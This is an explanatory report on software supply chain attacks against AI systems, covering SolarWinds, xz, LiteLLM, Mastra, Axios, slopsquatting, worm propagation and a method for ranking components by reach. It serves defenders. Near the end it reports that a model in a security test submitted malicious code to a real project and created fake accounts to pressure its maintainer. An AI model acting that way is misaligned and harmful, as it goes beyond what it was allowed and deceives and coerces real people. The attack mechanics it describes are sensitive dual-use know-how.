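# Software Supply Chain Attacks on AI and the Security of National AI Infrastructure

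## How AI systems depend on other people's software

Like most modern software, an AI system consists largely of parts that its owner did not write. A company that offers a chatbot may write only a fairly small program and combine it with free code that volunteers maintain, a model that another firm trained, drivers from a chip maker, and machines in someone else's data centre. Engineers call this collection the software supply chain. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) defines the chain broadly, from the programs that gather the first training data to those that deliver the final answer. An attacker who alters one shared part can get into every system that uses it.

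### One answer, traced backwards

When a customer uses a bank's chatbot, the program on the screen is the application. The bank's developers wrote it, but probably built it on ready-made packages such as LangChain, a toolkit for linking model calls. Each of these packages is a dependency, a piece of software that another piece needs. LangChain has its own dependencies, and those have more. These are transitive dependencies of the application, because the bank's developers didn't choose them directly. All of these packages come from a package registry, a public service from which developers install software, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. One command installs them all, and there can be many. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 transitive packages behind 48 common open-source projects.

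The application often reaches the model through an AI gateway, such as the popular LiteLLM, which is software that passes requests to many AI providers and holds the keys for all of them. The gateway may send the question to a commercial provider such as OpenAI, where the layers below still exist but the bank cannot inspect them. Or it may send the question to an inference server that the bank runs itself. This is a program, such as vLLM, that loads a model onto GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and calculates the reply.

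The inference server loads the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The bank most likely downloaded them from a model hub, a public service that hosts trained models and datasets. The largest hub, Hugging Face, held over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to Melina Beykou's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. Several groups may have worked on the model before the bank downloaded it. For example, one might train a base model, another adapt it to banking, and a third compress it to run on cheaper chips.

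A model's weights depend on the training framework and the datasets used to produce them. The framework, such as PyTorch, is the library that performs the training computations. The datasets come from web crawls, purchased feeds and human labellers, and a source can change its contents without issuing a new version number or equivalent.

Training and serving both usually run inside a container image, a file that bundles a program with the system libraries it needs. Many teams start from a base image that NVIDIA publishes, so a patch to that image changes both the training jobs and the live services built on it. The GPU driver, which the operating system uses to control the chips, sits below the container. The data centre is the bottom layer, which includes power, cooling, and cluster software such as Kubernetes or Slurm that assigns work to machines.

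The build pipeline, also called CI/CD, is the automated system that tests, packages and publishes software. It never handles the customer's question, but it affects nearly every component described above. To do its work, it needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that give a person or program access to a system. Anyone who controls the pipeline can therefore publish software as its owner.

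### What counts as a supply chain attack

In *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, officially defined a software supply chain attack as one in which someone infiltrates a software vendor's network and plants malicious code before the vendor sends the product to customers. That definition fits AI imperfectly, because much of the software in the bank's chatbot has no vendor, only a few people with publishing rights, though CISA's list of common techniques already includes tampering with open-source code, alongside hijacked updates and subverted code signing (the cryptographic signature that identifies a program's publisher). This report therefore defines a software supply chain attack more broadly, as one that reaches its victims through software, a model or a service they already trust.

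In a direct intrusion, by contrast, the attacker targets the victim's own systems, using a stolen password or a deceptive email. CISA also has a separate category for trusted relationship attacks, in which the intruder breaks into a contractor and uses the contractor's existing connection to reach the target. These attacks don't require tampering with a product.

Sources differ on whether exploiting an accidental flaw counts as a supply chain attack. In early 2021 attackers used previously unknown bugs in Microsoft Exchange, an email server, to get into organisations around the world. Nobody had planted the bugs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would still class a case like this under supply chains. Its example is MOVEit, a file-transfer product in which one flaw exposed more than 2,500 organisations in 2023. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026), a study of attacks on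 chip-design software, separates accidental weaknesses from deliberate tampering. The distinction is worth keeping because the best defence against an accidental flaw is to install the vendor's update at once, whereas in a supply chain attack the update itself may carry the malware.

An interruption in chip supply is a different problem from a software supply chain attack. In November 2025, carmakers stopped receiving chips from Nexperia when China put export controls on them, after the Dutch government moved to take control of the company's European facility. The shortage did not give an attacker control of anyone's computers. Stockpiles and alternative manufacturers help with a shortage, but they do very little against a malicious software package.

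### How an attack proceeds

*Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* divides an attack into injection, propagation and exploitation. Recent attacks on AI software make it useful to spell out a little more:

1. The attacker compromises a supplier, by getting at its source code, its build machines or its publishing account.
2. The supplier's normal channel delivers the change. If the supplier's own systems sign the release, the signature is valid.
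3. The malicious code runs on the victim's machine, with whatever privileges the legitimate software had.
4. It collects credentials.
5. Some of those credentials belong to people who publish software themselves, and the attacker moves on to them.

Updates give an attacker who has compromised a software vendor an easy way to reach its customers. CISA notes that many products need frequent contact with their vendor's network, and that antivirus and IT management tools in particular require high privileges on almost every machine. The attacker can also withhold an update, leaving customers with a weakness they believe they have fixed.

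The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM shows how one software compromise can lead to another. Attackers published two malicious versions of the gateway on PyPI. Its developers said they believed the compromise had come through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in their build pipeline, according to a notice that METU, a Turkish university, repeated to its users in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. The malicious code took cloud credentials, login keys and Kubernetes secrets. It also spread to Kubernetes clusters, according to *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) records that by 30 March the developers had rebuilt the pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks. On 21 October that pipeline built, signed and published another credential-stealing version,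 according to LiteLLM (2026).

### SolarWinds and the build machine

The best-known supply chain attack, on the Texas company SolarWinds, predates the chatbot boom. Many American government agencies used the company's network monitoring product, Orion. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the break-in began as early as January 2019 and that the government later identified the intruder as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers first inserted test code into Orion, then in February 2020 added a backdoor, a hidden way in.

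The attackers inserted their code while the software was being compiled, which made it hard to find. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, one of the firms that investigated, describes a program on the build server that waited for Orion to compile, swapped one source file for a malicious copy, and restored the original afterward. A developer who reviewed the stored source code would have seen nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the compromised software with its own certificate and offered it to customers from late March to early June.

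On a customer's machine, the backdoor lay dormant for about two weeks, then gathered information and contacted the attackers, who decided whether the victim was worth more effort. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update and that the attackers went on to compromise fewer than 100. The victims included nine federal agencies. Defenders should plan around the larger figure, because it measures how many systems an attacker can reach by compromising one component. These attackers wanted to spy, but GAO observes that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations. The security firm FireEye disclosed the backdoor in December 2020, more than eight months after the first compromised update went out.

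### xz and the patient contributor

The attack on xz, a free compression library, did not require a break-in. Lasse Collin had maintained xz for years as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, reconstructs what happened from public emails and code changes.

Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021, then contributed more useful work. In the spring of 2022, other correspondents, whose addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, began complaining that Collin was too slow and should hand the project over. Cox thinks they were probably invented to put pressure on Collin. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and began making releases in March 2023. The release of 24 February 2024 contained a backdoor.

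The xz backdoor targeted SSH, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely, and would have let the attacker run commands without logging in. SSH does not use xz directly, but Debian, Fedora and some other versions of Linux modify it to work with a system library that used xz. An administrator could therefore have checked every package that SSH itself requires without finding xz.

Checking the signatures would not have revealed the attack either, because the attacker, Jia Tan, was a maintainer and the signatures were genuine. In a statement that Solar Designer (2024) copied to a security mailing list, Collin confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed the bad archives.

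Andres Freund, a developer who says he is not a security researcher, found the backdoor after noticing that SSH logins on a test system were using too much processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) on 29 March, five weeks after the release. Few Linux versions had adopted the malicious code by then, and most of those were pre-release versions. A slightly faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer, so the discovery is weak evidence that open source can police itself. Nobody knows how many contributors are patiently preparing similar attacks through other small libraries.

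### What AI adds

Everything so far applies to any software. AI systems inherit all of it and add some difficulties of their own, starting with the weights.

Source code is readable, at least in principle. Once Freund knew where to look, he and others could work out what the xz backdoor did. Cesarano and Monperrus contrast such "symbolic" artifacts, whose behaviour follows from written logic, with "trained" ones, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no reader can interpret by inspection. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, can confirm that the bank received exactly the file the hub published. It cannot reveal a model backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that is trained into a model and appears only in response to a chosen trigger. An attacker also does not have to alter the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*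 (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers for the model, among the things a supply chain attacker can alter.

Rebuilding ordinary software can reveal tampering, but retraining a model normally cannot. If a build is reproducible, a second machine compiling the same source should produce a bit-for-bit identical file, so a mismatch is a sign of tampering. This check could have exposed the swapped file at SolarWinds. Retrained models, however, are expected to differ. *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for verifying training, explains that two honest runs from different random starting points end in different but equally valid weights.

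Fixing the starting point solves only part of the problem. Computers round as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips split them differently. The resulting discrepancies compound over a long training run.

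Training can be reproduced exactly under some conditions, so Cesarano and Monperrus go too far in calling it inherently non-reproducible. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that careful settings can make a run repeatable on one platform with one software version, though generally not across different hardware. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went further and forced every calculation into a fixed order, which slowed training somewhat. Anyone can replay a step of their model's training on an ordinary computer and get the same bits. The model has 1.6 billion parameters, small by current standards, and Donaghy and colleagues present it as the first language model that outsiders can audit this way. No such check exists for the models that companies and governments download, which limits how far a buyer can verify them.

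The software around AI models also attracts attackers because of the credentials it holds. A gateway holds keys for every AI provider an organisation pays. A build pipeline in an AI company may hold keys to package registries, model hubs and production clusters, so a single theft lets an intruder alter both the code and the models. The intruder can also gain expensive GPU time, private weights and data. IT management tools have long been attractive for similar reasons, so the difference is one of degree, but the software around AI models is also newer. Old security mistakes now expose much more valuable machines. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes inference servers that require no login and configuration files that expose provider keys to the internet.

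### Why a national facility has the same problem

Sovereign AI is AI capability that a country controls, to some stated degree, across data, models, computing and staff. It usually depends on a national AI facility, meaning a data centre or supercomputer.

A government that owns a data centre controls who enters it and whose work runs first, but the software still comes from outside. If a ministry moves the bank's chatbot into a state data centre, the packages still come from PyPI, the driver from the chip maker and quite possibly the weights from Hugging Face. A country that trains its own model replaces the weights and perhaps much of the data, but keeps the framework, the container image and the driver. Cutting the facility off from the internet makes stolen credentials harder to send out, but staff must still bring in updates, which may contain malicious code. In the SolarWinds case,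 the attackers' code arrived in updates to Orion, which the nine federal agencies had installed to monitor their own networks.

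## Finding the components whose compromise would do most damage

Operators of AI systems depend on more outside components than they can inspect, so they have to decide which ones deserve the most attention. A good way to decide is by reach, the number of systems an attacker can get to by compromising one component. Working out reach requires mapping what depends on what and which credentials each component can read.

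### How large the map gets

Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers at KTH in Stockholm, got their figure of 11,508 packages by assembling a reference AI system on paper. They listed the jobs the system has to do, such as scheduling training runs or storing documents for search, and had a language model propose open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, for example an AI lab's engineering blog, confirmed that somebody uses it in production. The final list had 48 projects, with at least one for every job and each fixed to one released version.

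The 48 projects list 4,664 packages in their own dependency files, and those packages require the rest. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages another 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. An operator who adopts these projects therefore also takes on nearly four times as much code that they did not choose.

Probably no company runs exactly these 48 projects, and a bank with one chatbot needs far fewer, so the ratio and the location of the code are more useful than the total. Shared infrastructure, such as container and monitoring software, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines and most of the transitive packages. Much of it is not specific to AI, so a team that reviewed only its "AI software" would miss it.

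The graph also has gaps, some of them in places an attacker would want to target. It contains only the links that a package manager can work out, so it omits those from a training job to the GPU driver, which loads when the job starts, and from a container to the Linux kernel underneath. For components written in C and C++, Cesarano and Monperrus recorded only direct dependencies. They also left out vendored code, which is other people's code copied into a project's own folders. The graph usually misses tools that run only in the build pipeline, because these tend to be listed in workflow files, which package managers don't read.

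### Counting reach

An organisation mapping its own dependencies can start with the systems it cannot do without. For each one, it lists the components whose code runs there, the services the system calls and the tools that build it. It then lists the credentials that code in each of these places can read, and what each credential gives access to. To find a component's reach, the organisation marks every system where the component's code runs or whose traffic it handles. It then marks every system that an attacker could change with credentials found on the marked systems, and repeats this step until it finds no new ones.

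Suppose the bank runs three AI applications: a customer chatbot, a search tool for staff and a program that summarises fraud reports. Each holds two credentials, a database password and a key to cloud storage. All three send their requests through one AI gateway, which holds keys for four AI providers. The bank builds the applications and the gateway on the same base image. The bank's build pipeline runs a security scanner on each new version and holds three credentials, one for the source code, one for publishing container images and one for the production cluster. Including the pipeline, the bank has five systems holding thirteen credentials. Nothing in the applications or the gateway gives access to the pipeline.

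| Compromised component | Systems where its code runs | Credentials it can read there | Reach, in systems | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Base image | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Build-time scanner | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |

An attacker who compromises the gateway gets the four provider keys but cannot access the applications' databases. The attacker can also read the questions from all three applications and change the answers, which is why the gateway's reach is four. Malicious code in the base image runs inside the three applications and the gateway and reads all ten of their credentials.

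The scanner ranks first, even though it looks like the least serious problem because it runs in one place and reads only three credentials. With those three, an attacker can publish altered versions of all the applications and the gateway, and the altered versions can read the other ten credentials. An engineer who searched the running applications for the scanner would not find it, because it finishes before the applications start.

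This has happened to scanners. The criminal group TeamPCP, which attacked Trivy, obtained credentials belonging to open-source scanning tools and pushed malicious code to everything the tools could access, according to MITRE's *TeamPCP* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers and their methods.

The ranking depends as much on each component's permissions as on the component itself. If the bank moves the scanner into a separate job that holds no credentials, a compromised scanner can affect only that job, and the base image becomes the highest-ranked component. Moving the scanner takes much less work than reading its source code.

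Counts also need some judgement. The bank can replace a provider key in minutes, but it cannot undo the copying of a customer database. A component that reaches only the payment system may deserve more attention than one that reaches three internal search tools. Counting is still the right place to begin, because people tend to know which of their systems matter but not which small tools can change them.

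### What a bill of materials records

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a system. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, typically lists each package's name, version and supplier, often with a hash, and which package required it. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets.

Such a list is most useful after a problem is found in a component, when an organisation needs to know whether and where it uses that component. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could do this systematically, because no software connected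 the dataset to the models that came from it.

The June 2026 attack on Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI agents, is a good test of how much a bill of materials can catch in ordinary software. According to Microsoft (2026), the attacker took over the npm account of one maintainer, who had publishing rights to all Mastra packages. On 17 June the attacker used the account to release new versions of more than 140 of them. This took 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack*.

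Line counts are a poor guide to how much harm code can do. The only change to the main package was one new dependency, easy-day-js, whose name imitates dayjs, a date library with 57 million weekly downloads. Its harmful part was a 4,572-byte script that ran automatically during installation and fetched more malware. The attack worked even if the developer never used the package or started the application.

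The attacker had published version 1.11.21 of easy-day-js, a clean copy of dayjs, the day before, on the morning of 16 June. Version 1.11.22, with the script, followed about 18 hours later, and the Mastra releases came 19 minutes after that. Those releases specified version 1.11.21 or any compatible later one, so npm fetched 1.11.22. A bill of materials copied from Mastra's declared dependencies could therefore have listed the clean version. One made from what npm installed would have listed the malicious version, and a security team could have searched for it to find the affected machines.

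A single account could publish all 140 packages, but a list of packages would not show this. A dependency map shows them as separate components, each with modest reach, even though the attacker had to compromise only that account. A map should also include the accounts that can publish each component, at least for components near the top of the ranking.

An SBOM also usually lists only what a team ships, so the scanner in the bank's pipeline would not appear in any application's SBOM. Nor does an SBOM normally record which credentials a component can read. Without this information, the bank would have ranked the base image first. A container image may combine several upstream images and packages from several registries. Cesarano and Monperrus note that no single file declares the full set, so the bank has to scan the finished image to get an accurate list.

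AI systems also have dependencies that package lists have no field for. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model, works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on. A search index works only with the model that converted its documents into numbers. If somebody replaces either model, the system may keep running but give worse answers. If a bank uses a commercial provider's model, its bill of materials can record the model's name, but the provider may change the model behind that name.

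Some of these omissions are deliberate. Model makers may regard their training methods as trade secrets, have licences that forbid them to disclose their data, or worry that a full list would invite lawsuits. Cesarano and Monperrus expect that regulation or contracts will eventually have to make some disclosure compulsory.

Public code and model tags can reveal part of a model's reach even without such lists. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) starts with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged. The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the models' names and found 3,757 of them in use, in more than 5,000 repositories. They then used Hugging Face tags to find 419 models that others had fine-tuned from the flagged ones.

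One of the flagged models, a small classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. Nguyen and colleagues found 449 repositories and 82 public applications that refer to it, and 24 models built from it. Its file format allows code to run when the model is loaded, which is a weakness but doesn't prove that anyone put malicious code there. Some of the 24 derived models use the same format. The model is probably used more widely than these counts show, because a GitHub search doesn't cover private company code. The study covers only flagged models, so it doesn't show how heavily the hub as a whole relies on a few base models.

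### Who attacks shared software

TeamPCP has been active since at least September 2025, according to MITRE. It began with ransomware and cryptocurrency theft, then in early 2026 turned to stealing credentials through developers' tools. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), an alert from July, lists the security scanners Trivy and KICS, LiteLLM, and a software kit from the telecoms company Telnyx among the tools the group altered. The group also used a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, which spreads through packages on both npm and PyPI.

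The group sought money in several ways. It named victims on a leak site and threatened to release their data, sold stolen code, and worked with the ransomware gangs Vect and CipherForce. AI companies were among its victims, and MITRE records that it took source code from the French developer Mistral AI. The group also deleted files on some Kubernetes clusters, so victims could not assume that attackers seeking money would leave their systems working.

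Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August 2026 and charged them with computer offences. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that police estimate the campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and took over 500,000 credentials. They put the worldwide cost of cleaning up in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The case was still open when police made these estimates, and the charges are allegations.

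Police described a highly organised syndicate whose members were paid in cryptocurrency, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, partly disagrees. Eriksen described a group that fits no usual category and was not especially sophisticated, but was quick to turn other people's published exploits and malware into working attacks. Eriksen also said the group's worm was a copy of Shai-Hulud. The original compromised more than 180 npm packages in September 2025, and its author is unknown.

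If Eriksen is right, the arrests should reassure defenders only a little, because others can copy the same material. TeamPCP made copying easier by publishing its worm's code. Whoever carried out the second attack on LiteLLM did so in October, eight weeks after the arrests.

The other well-documented attacker, which Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet, works for a state but also wants money. Microsoft describes it as a North Korean state actor that mainly targets finance and cryptocurrency. One of its targets was Axios, a popular JavaScript library for sending web requests. Google's analysis, *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), puts the library's downloads at more than 100 million a week, while Microsoft puts them at over 70 million.

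Control of a maintainer's account was again the step that failed. According to AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, the attacker tricked a trusted maintainer and released two malicious versions of Axios on 31 March 2026. The library's own code did not change. As with Mastra, the new versions added a dependency with an installation script, and the attacker had first published a clean version of that dependency to give it a history. The script downloaded a program that let the attacker control the machine remotely, then deleted itself and left a clean-looking package description behind. A list of components made at the time of installation is therefore better evidence of what was installed than the contents of the folder a week later.

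Google and Microsoft use different names for the group, but Microsoft notes that the two overlap. Larsen and colleagues based their attribution on an updated version of malware the group had used before, and on servers linked to its earlier operations. Microsoft attributes the Mastra attack to the same group with high confidence. With medium confidence, AWS also links the group to the compromises of two popular npm packages, debug and chalk, in September 2025, and of a little-used one, typo-crypto, in March 2025. AWS thinks typo-crypto was a rehearsal, which would mean the group had practised for a year before it attacked Axios.

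In the Mastra attack, the malware checked three web browsers for 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions and copied the browsing history. Microsoft also observed the attackers installing another backdoor on high-value machines, in some cases with the highest system privileges. The attackers had broken into the computers of people who build AI agents, apparently to look for cryptocurrency, but an intruder with the same access could also copy an AI company's model weights or publish altered software.

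### Why shared components attract attackers

These cases fit a simple economic argument:

1. Compromising a component costs roughly the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million, since the work lies in getting control of one account or one build machine.
2. The return grows with the number of users, because each installation may yield credentials, money or access.
3. Attackers have limited time and choose targets that offer more return for the same cost.
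4. Widely shared components should therefore attract more attacks than equally well-protected components with few users.

The attacker's expected profit is *n* × *t* × *v* − *C*, where *n* is the number of installations per hour, *t* is the hours until someone removes the malicious version, *v* is the average value of one installation to the attacker, and *C* is the cost of the compromise. The argument assumes that *C*, *t* and *v* stay fixed as *n* grows.

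People who trust popular open-source software reply that *t* depends on a package's popularity. Thousands of developers and several security companies watch a package like Axios, so a malicious version will not last long. Popular projects may also have better security, which would raise *C*.

Some malicious releases have been caught quickly. The malicious versions of Axios were a threat for about three hours, compared with five weeks for the xz backdoor and more than eight months for the one in SolarWinds. Microsoft's monitoring detected the malicious version of easy-day-js six minutes after its release.

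But *t* would have to fall as fast as *n* rises to cancel the advantage of popularity. At 100 million downloads a week, people and automated systems download Axios about 1.8 million times in three hours. A package with 1,000 weekly downloads would need 34 years to reach that number, or 24 years on Microsoft's lower figure for Axios. If its malware went unnoticed for a year, it would be downloaded only 52,000 times. Many Axios users would have received an older, clean version, because projects often fix the version they install, but this would reduce the obscure package's count by a similar proportion.

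The debug and chalk attack gives a more direct measurement, having affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to figures from the security company Wiz that AWS cites. Malware that runs during installation can act quickly, and removing the package doesn't invalidate the credentials it has already stolen. The FBI warns that TeamPCP's associates are likely to use stolen credentials long after the first break-in.

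There is weaker evidence that popular projects are harder to attack. Axios and Mastra normally published through an automated pipeline, which is safer than having a person upload files with a stored password. But both still allowed maintainers to publish manually, and the attackers used maintainers' accounts to do this. The unusual upload helped Microsoft notice the Mastra attack but did not prevent it. By contrast, the xz attacker spent more than two years compromising a library with one unpaid maintainer. The difficulty seems to depend on who can publish and how, and even a popular project can have weak controls on both.

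The second premise also has a problem, because attackers cannot make use of everyone they infect. The SolarWinds intruders pursued fewer than 100 of the nearly 18,000 customers within their reach. Doubling the number of customers they could reach would probably not have doubled the number they pursued. A larger pool still helps attackers, because they can pick the best victims from it, and criminals can sell surplus access or pass it to partners.

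The list of known attacks is also biased towards popular software, because security companies watch that software more closely. An obscure package may carry malware for years without anyone reporting it. The cases above show that popular components get attacked and that the damage spreads quickly, but not what share of all attacks targets popular components.

Some attackers have good reasons to avoid popular software. A spy who wants to get into one national facility gains little from a million other infections, any of which might expose the operation. A small package that the facility uses and hardly anybody monitors could suit the spy better. A tool with a few hundred users is also an excellent starting point for a worm that spreads by stealing publishing credentials, if those users publish software themselves.

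Defenders should rank components by how much of their own systems each one can reach, and use public popularity only as a hint about what criminals may attack next. For example, if a ministry's build pipeline runs a little-known converter that can read the pipeline's publishing credentials, that converter should rank near the top.

AI may make obscure components more attractive to attackers by lowering *C*. AWS reports that attackers can now surround a backdoor with thousands of lines of plausible generated code, convincing documentation and invented maintainers. Sloppy writing and copied code used to expose many malicious packages. Attackers can also register package names that AI coding assistants have made up and wait for someone to install them on an assistant's advice, which doesn't require compromising an existing project.

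An incident in July 2026 suggests that AI could take over some of the patient work as well. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, much as someone seems to have done to Lasse Collin in the xz case. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards, and the institute reported that no harm resulted. One incident is not enough to estimate how often such an attempt would succeed. But if a model can do most of the work the xz attack required, an attacker could try it on hundreds of small libraries at once.

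## Installing software packages

An attacker who has altered a package still needs somebody to install it. This usually takes one command, which a developer types or a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code, issues on its own. The package manager, the program that carries out the command, then works through four steps:

1. It asks a registry which versions exist and picks one, normally the newest that the project's settings allow.
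2. It reads that version's list of dependencies and repeats the search for each of them, until it has the full set.
3. It downloads and unpacks an archive for every package in the set.
4. It runs the install scripts that came with the packages, if its settings permit them.

### When the package's code runs

Install scripts give an attacker the earliest opportunity to run code on a user's machine. Until July 2026, npm by default ran the scripts of every package it installed, including indirect dependencies. Legitimate packages use these scripts to compile code for the user's machine. The scripts run with the user's privileges, so they can usually read the user's cloud keys and login keys. Python's installer is a little stricter. It unpacks a wheel, the prebuilt package format, without running the package's code, but it runs the author's build code when it installs a source package.

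Code can also run when the Python interpreter starts, because Python then reads every .pth file in its packages folder. These files mostly list where to find other code, but Python executes any line that begins with "import". A malicious .pth file therefore runs whenever any Python program starts in that environment, even one that never uses the package. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes malware that creates such a file and so keeps running after the developer uninstalls the package.

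The last opportunity for malicious code to run is at import, when a program loads the package. Legitimate packages also run code at import, so no setting can turn this off. On a build server, all three opportunities may occur within a few minutes, because automated tests import most of what the installer has just fetched.

### How a bad package gets chosen

The simplest trick is to give a malicious package a lookalike name, such as "rsquests" for the popular library requests. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), which presents a detector for malicious Python packages, reports 219 that public databases had missed. Most of the malicious packages imitated the name of a real one. They averaged fewer than 200 downloads each over three months, so each package reaches few people, but the method takes the attacker almost no effort.

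Attackers who hijack a maintainer's account reach far more people than those who rely on mistyped package names, as the Axios and Mastra attacks showed. The malicious code is in the package the developer meant to install, so careful typing doesn't help.

An attacker can also publish a package on a public registry under a name that an organisation uses only internally. Many organisations keep private packages on their own index and let the package manager search the public registry as well, so it may install the attacker's package instead of the private one. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

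The training framework PyTorch was attacked through one of its dependencies in December 2022. The project published nightly builds, which are test versions made every day, on its own index, together with a dependency called torchtriton. Somebody uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI. Python's installer, pip, gave PyPI precedence, so people who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the package from PyPI instead of PyTorch's own, according to PyTorch. Users of the stable version were unaffected.

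The malicious code ran when a program imported the triton library, which PyTorch did not do by default. It collected environment variables, where many programs keep their credentials, along with login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent this data out disguised as DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. The uploader later denied malicious intent and said the data had been deleted, according to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), but the people whose keys were taken could not verify the deletion.

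### Names that language models invent

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that language models have made up. An attacker can find such names by asking a model thousands of programming questions.

The best measurements of how often models invent package names come from two studies that used the same questions. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models and found that 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were invented. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked their answers against the live registries. The rates of invented packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini.

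The newer models did not improve much on the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, which already had a package hallucination rate of 3.6%. The improvement came among open models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the newer test, had a rate of 4.8%, similar to the commercial models. The test does not cover the stronger models released since, or agents that look up a package before installing it, which could avoid many of these errors.

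Small models that people run on their own computers can invent packages much more often. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) measured rates of 0 to 10% on routine coding tasks and 40 to 73% on prompts designed to make the model invent a package. The routine figure is more relevant to a ministry that uses a local model to keep its code confidential, since its developers are unlikely to write such prompts by accident very often.

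All five models Churilov tested produced the same 104 nonexistent package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several AI companies. Churilov estimates that a comparable search would cost about $1,160. Few people seem to be exploiting this. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered as real packages within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of them, and researchers may have registered some to reserve the names.

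An agent that checks whether a package exists before installing it will avoid an invented name only until an attacker registers that name. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had hosted malware at some point. Agents can also pick a malicious package that does exist. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), Google's guidance on these attacks, mentions a coding agent that helped add a malicious package to a legitimate cryptocurrency trading project.

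### How Mini Shai-Hulud spread

TeamPCP's worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, used hijacked accounts and install scripts to spread between packages without human help. Once it ran on a developer's machine or a build server, it searched for npm publishing tokens, the credentials that let a program release packages. With a working token, it listed every package the token's owner maintained, downloaded each one, added its own code and an install script, raised the version number and published the result under the owner's name. Anyone who installed the new version ran the worm, and if they published packages too, the process repeated.

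Most people who install a package publish nothing, so the worm's growth depended on reaching the few who publish many. It reached one of them in the AntV wave, when the attacker published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages linked to a single npm account, according to The Hacker News. Of these packages, 279 belonged to AntV, a family of charting tools, and the others included a chart component with about 1.1 million weekly downloads. The security company SafeDep found that nearly all of the versions came out within 22 minutes, or about one every two seconds, so no maintainer could have stepped in in time.

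The worm also posted stolen data to public GitHub repositories, and investigators found more than 2,500 such repositories. Fewer machines than that may have been affected, because the attacker could have used one stolen token to create several repositories. StepSecurity, another security company, nevertheless treats the repository count as a minimum for the number of machines affected.

An earlier wave, on 11 May 2026, hit AI companies directly. It affected more than 170 packages, including those of TanStack, a web development project whose release process the attackers had hijacked. It also included an unauthorized release, version 2.4.6, of mistralai, the Python package for using Mistral AI's models. The Hacker News reported that Mistral's investigation pointed to a developer's infected device.

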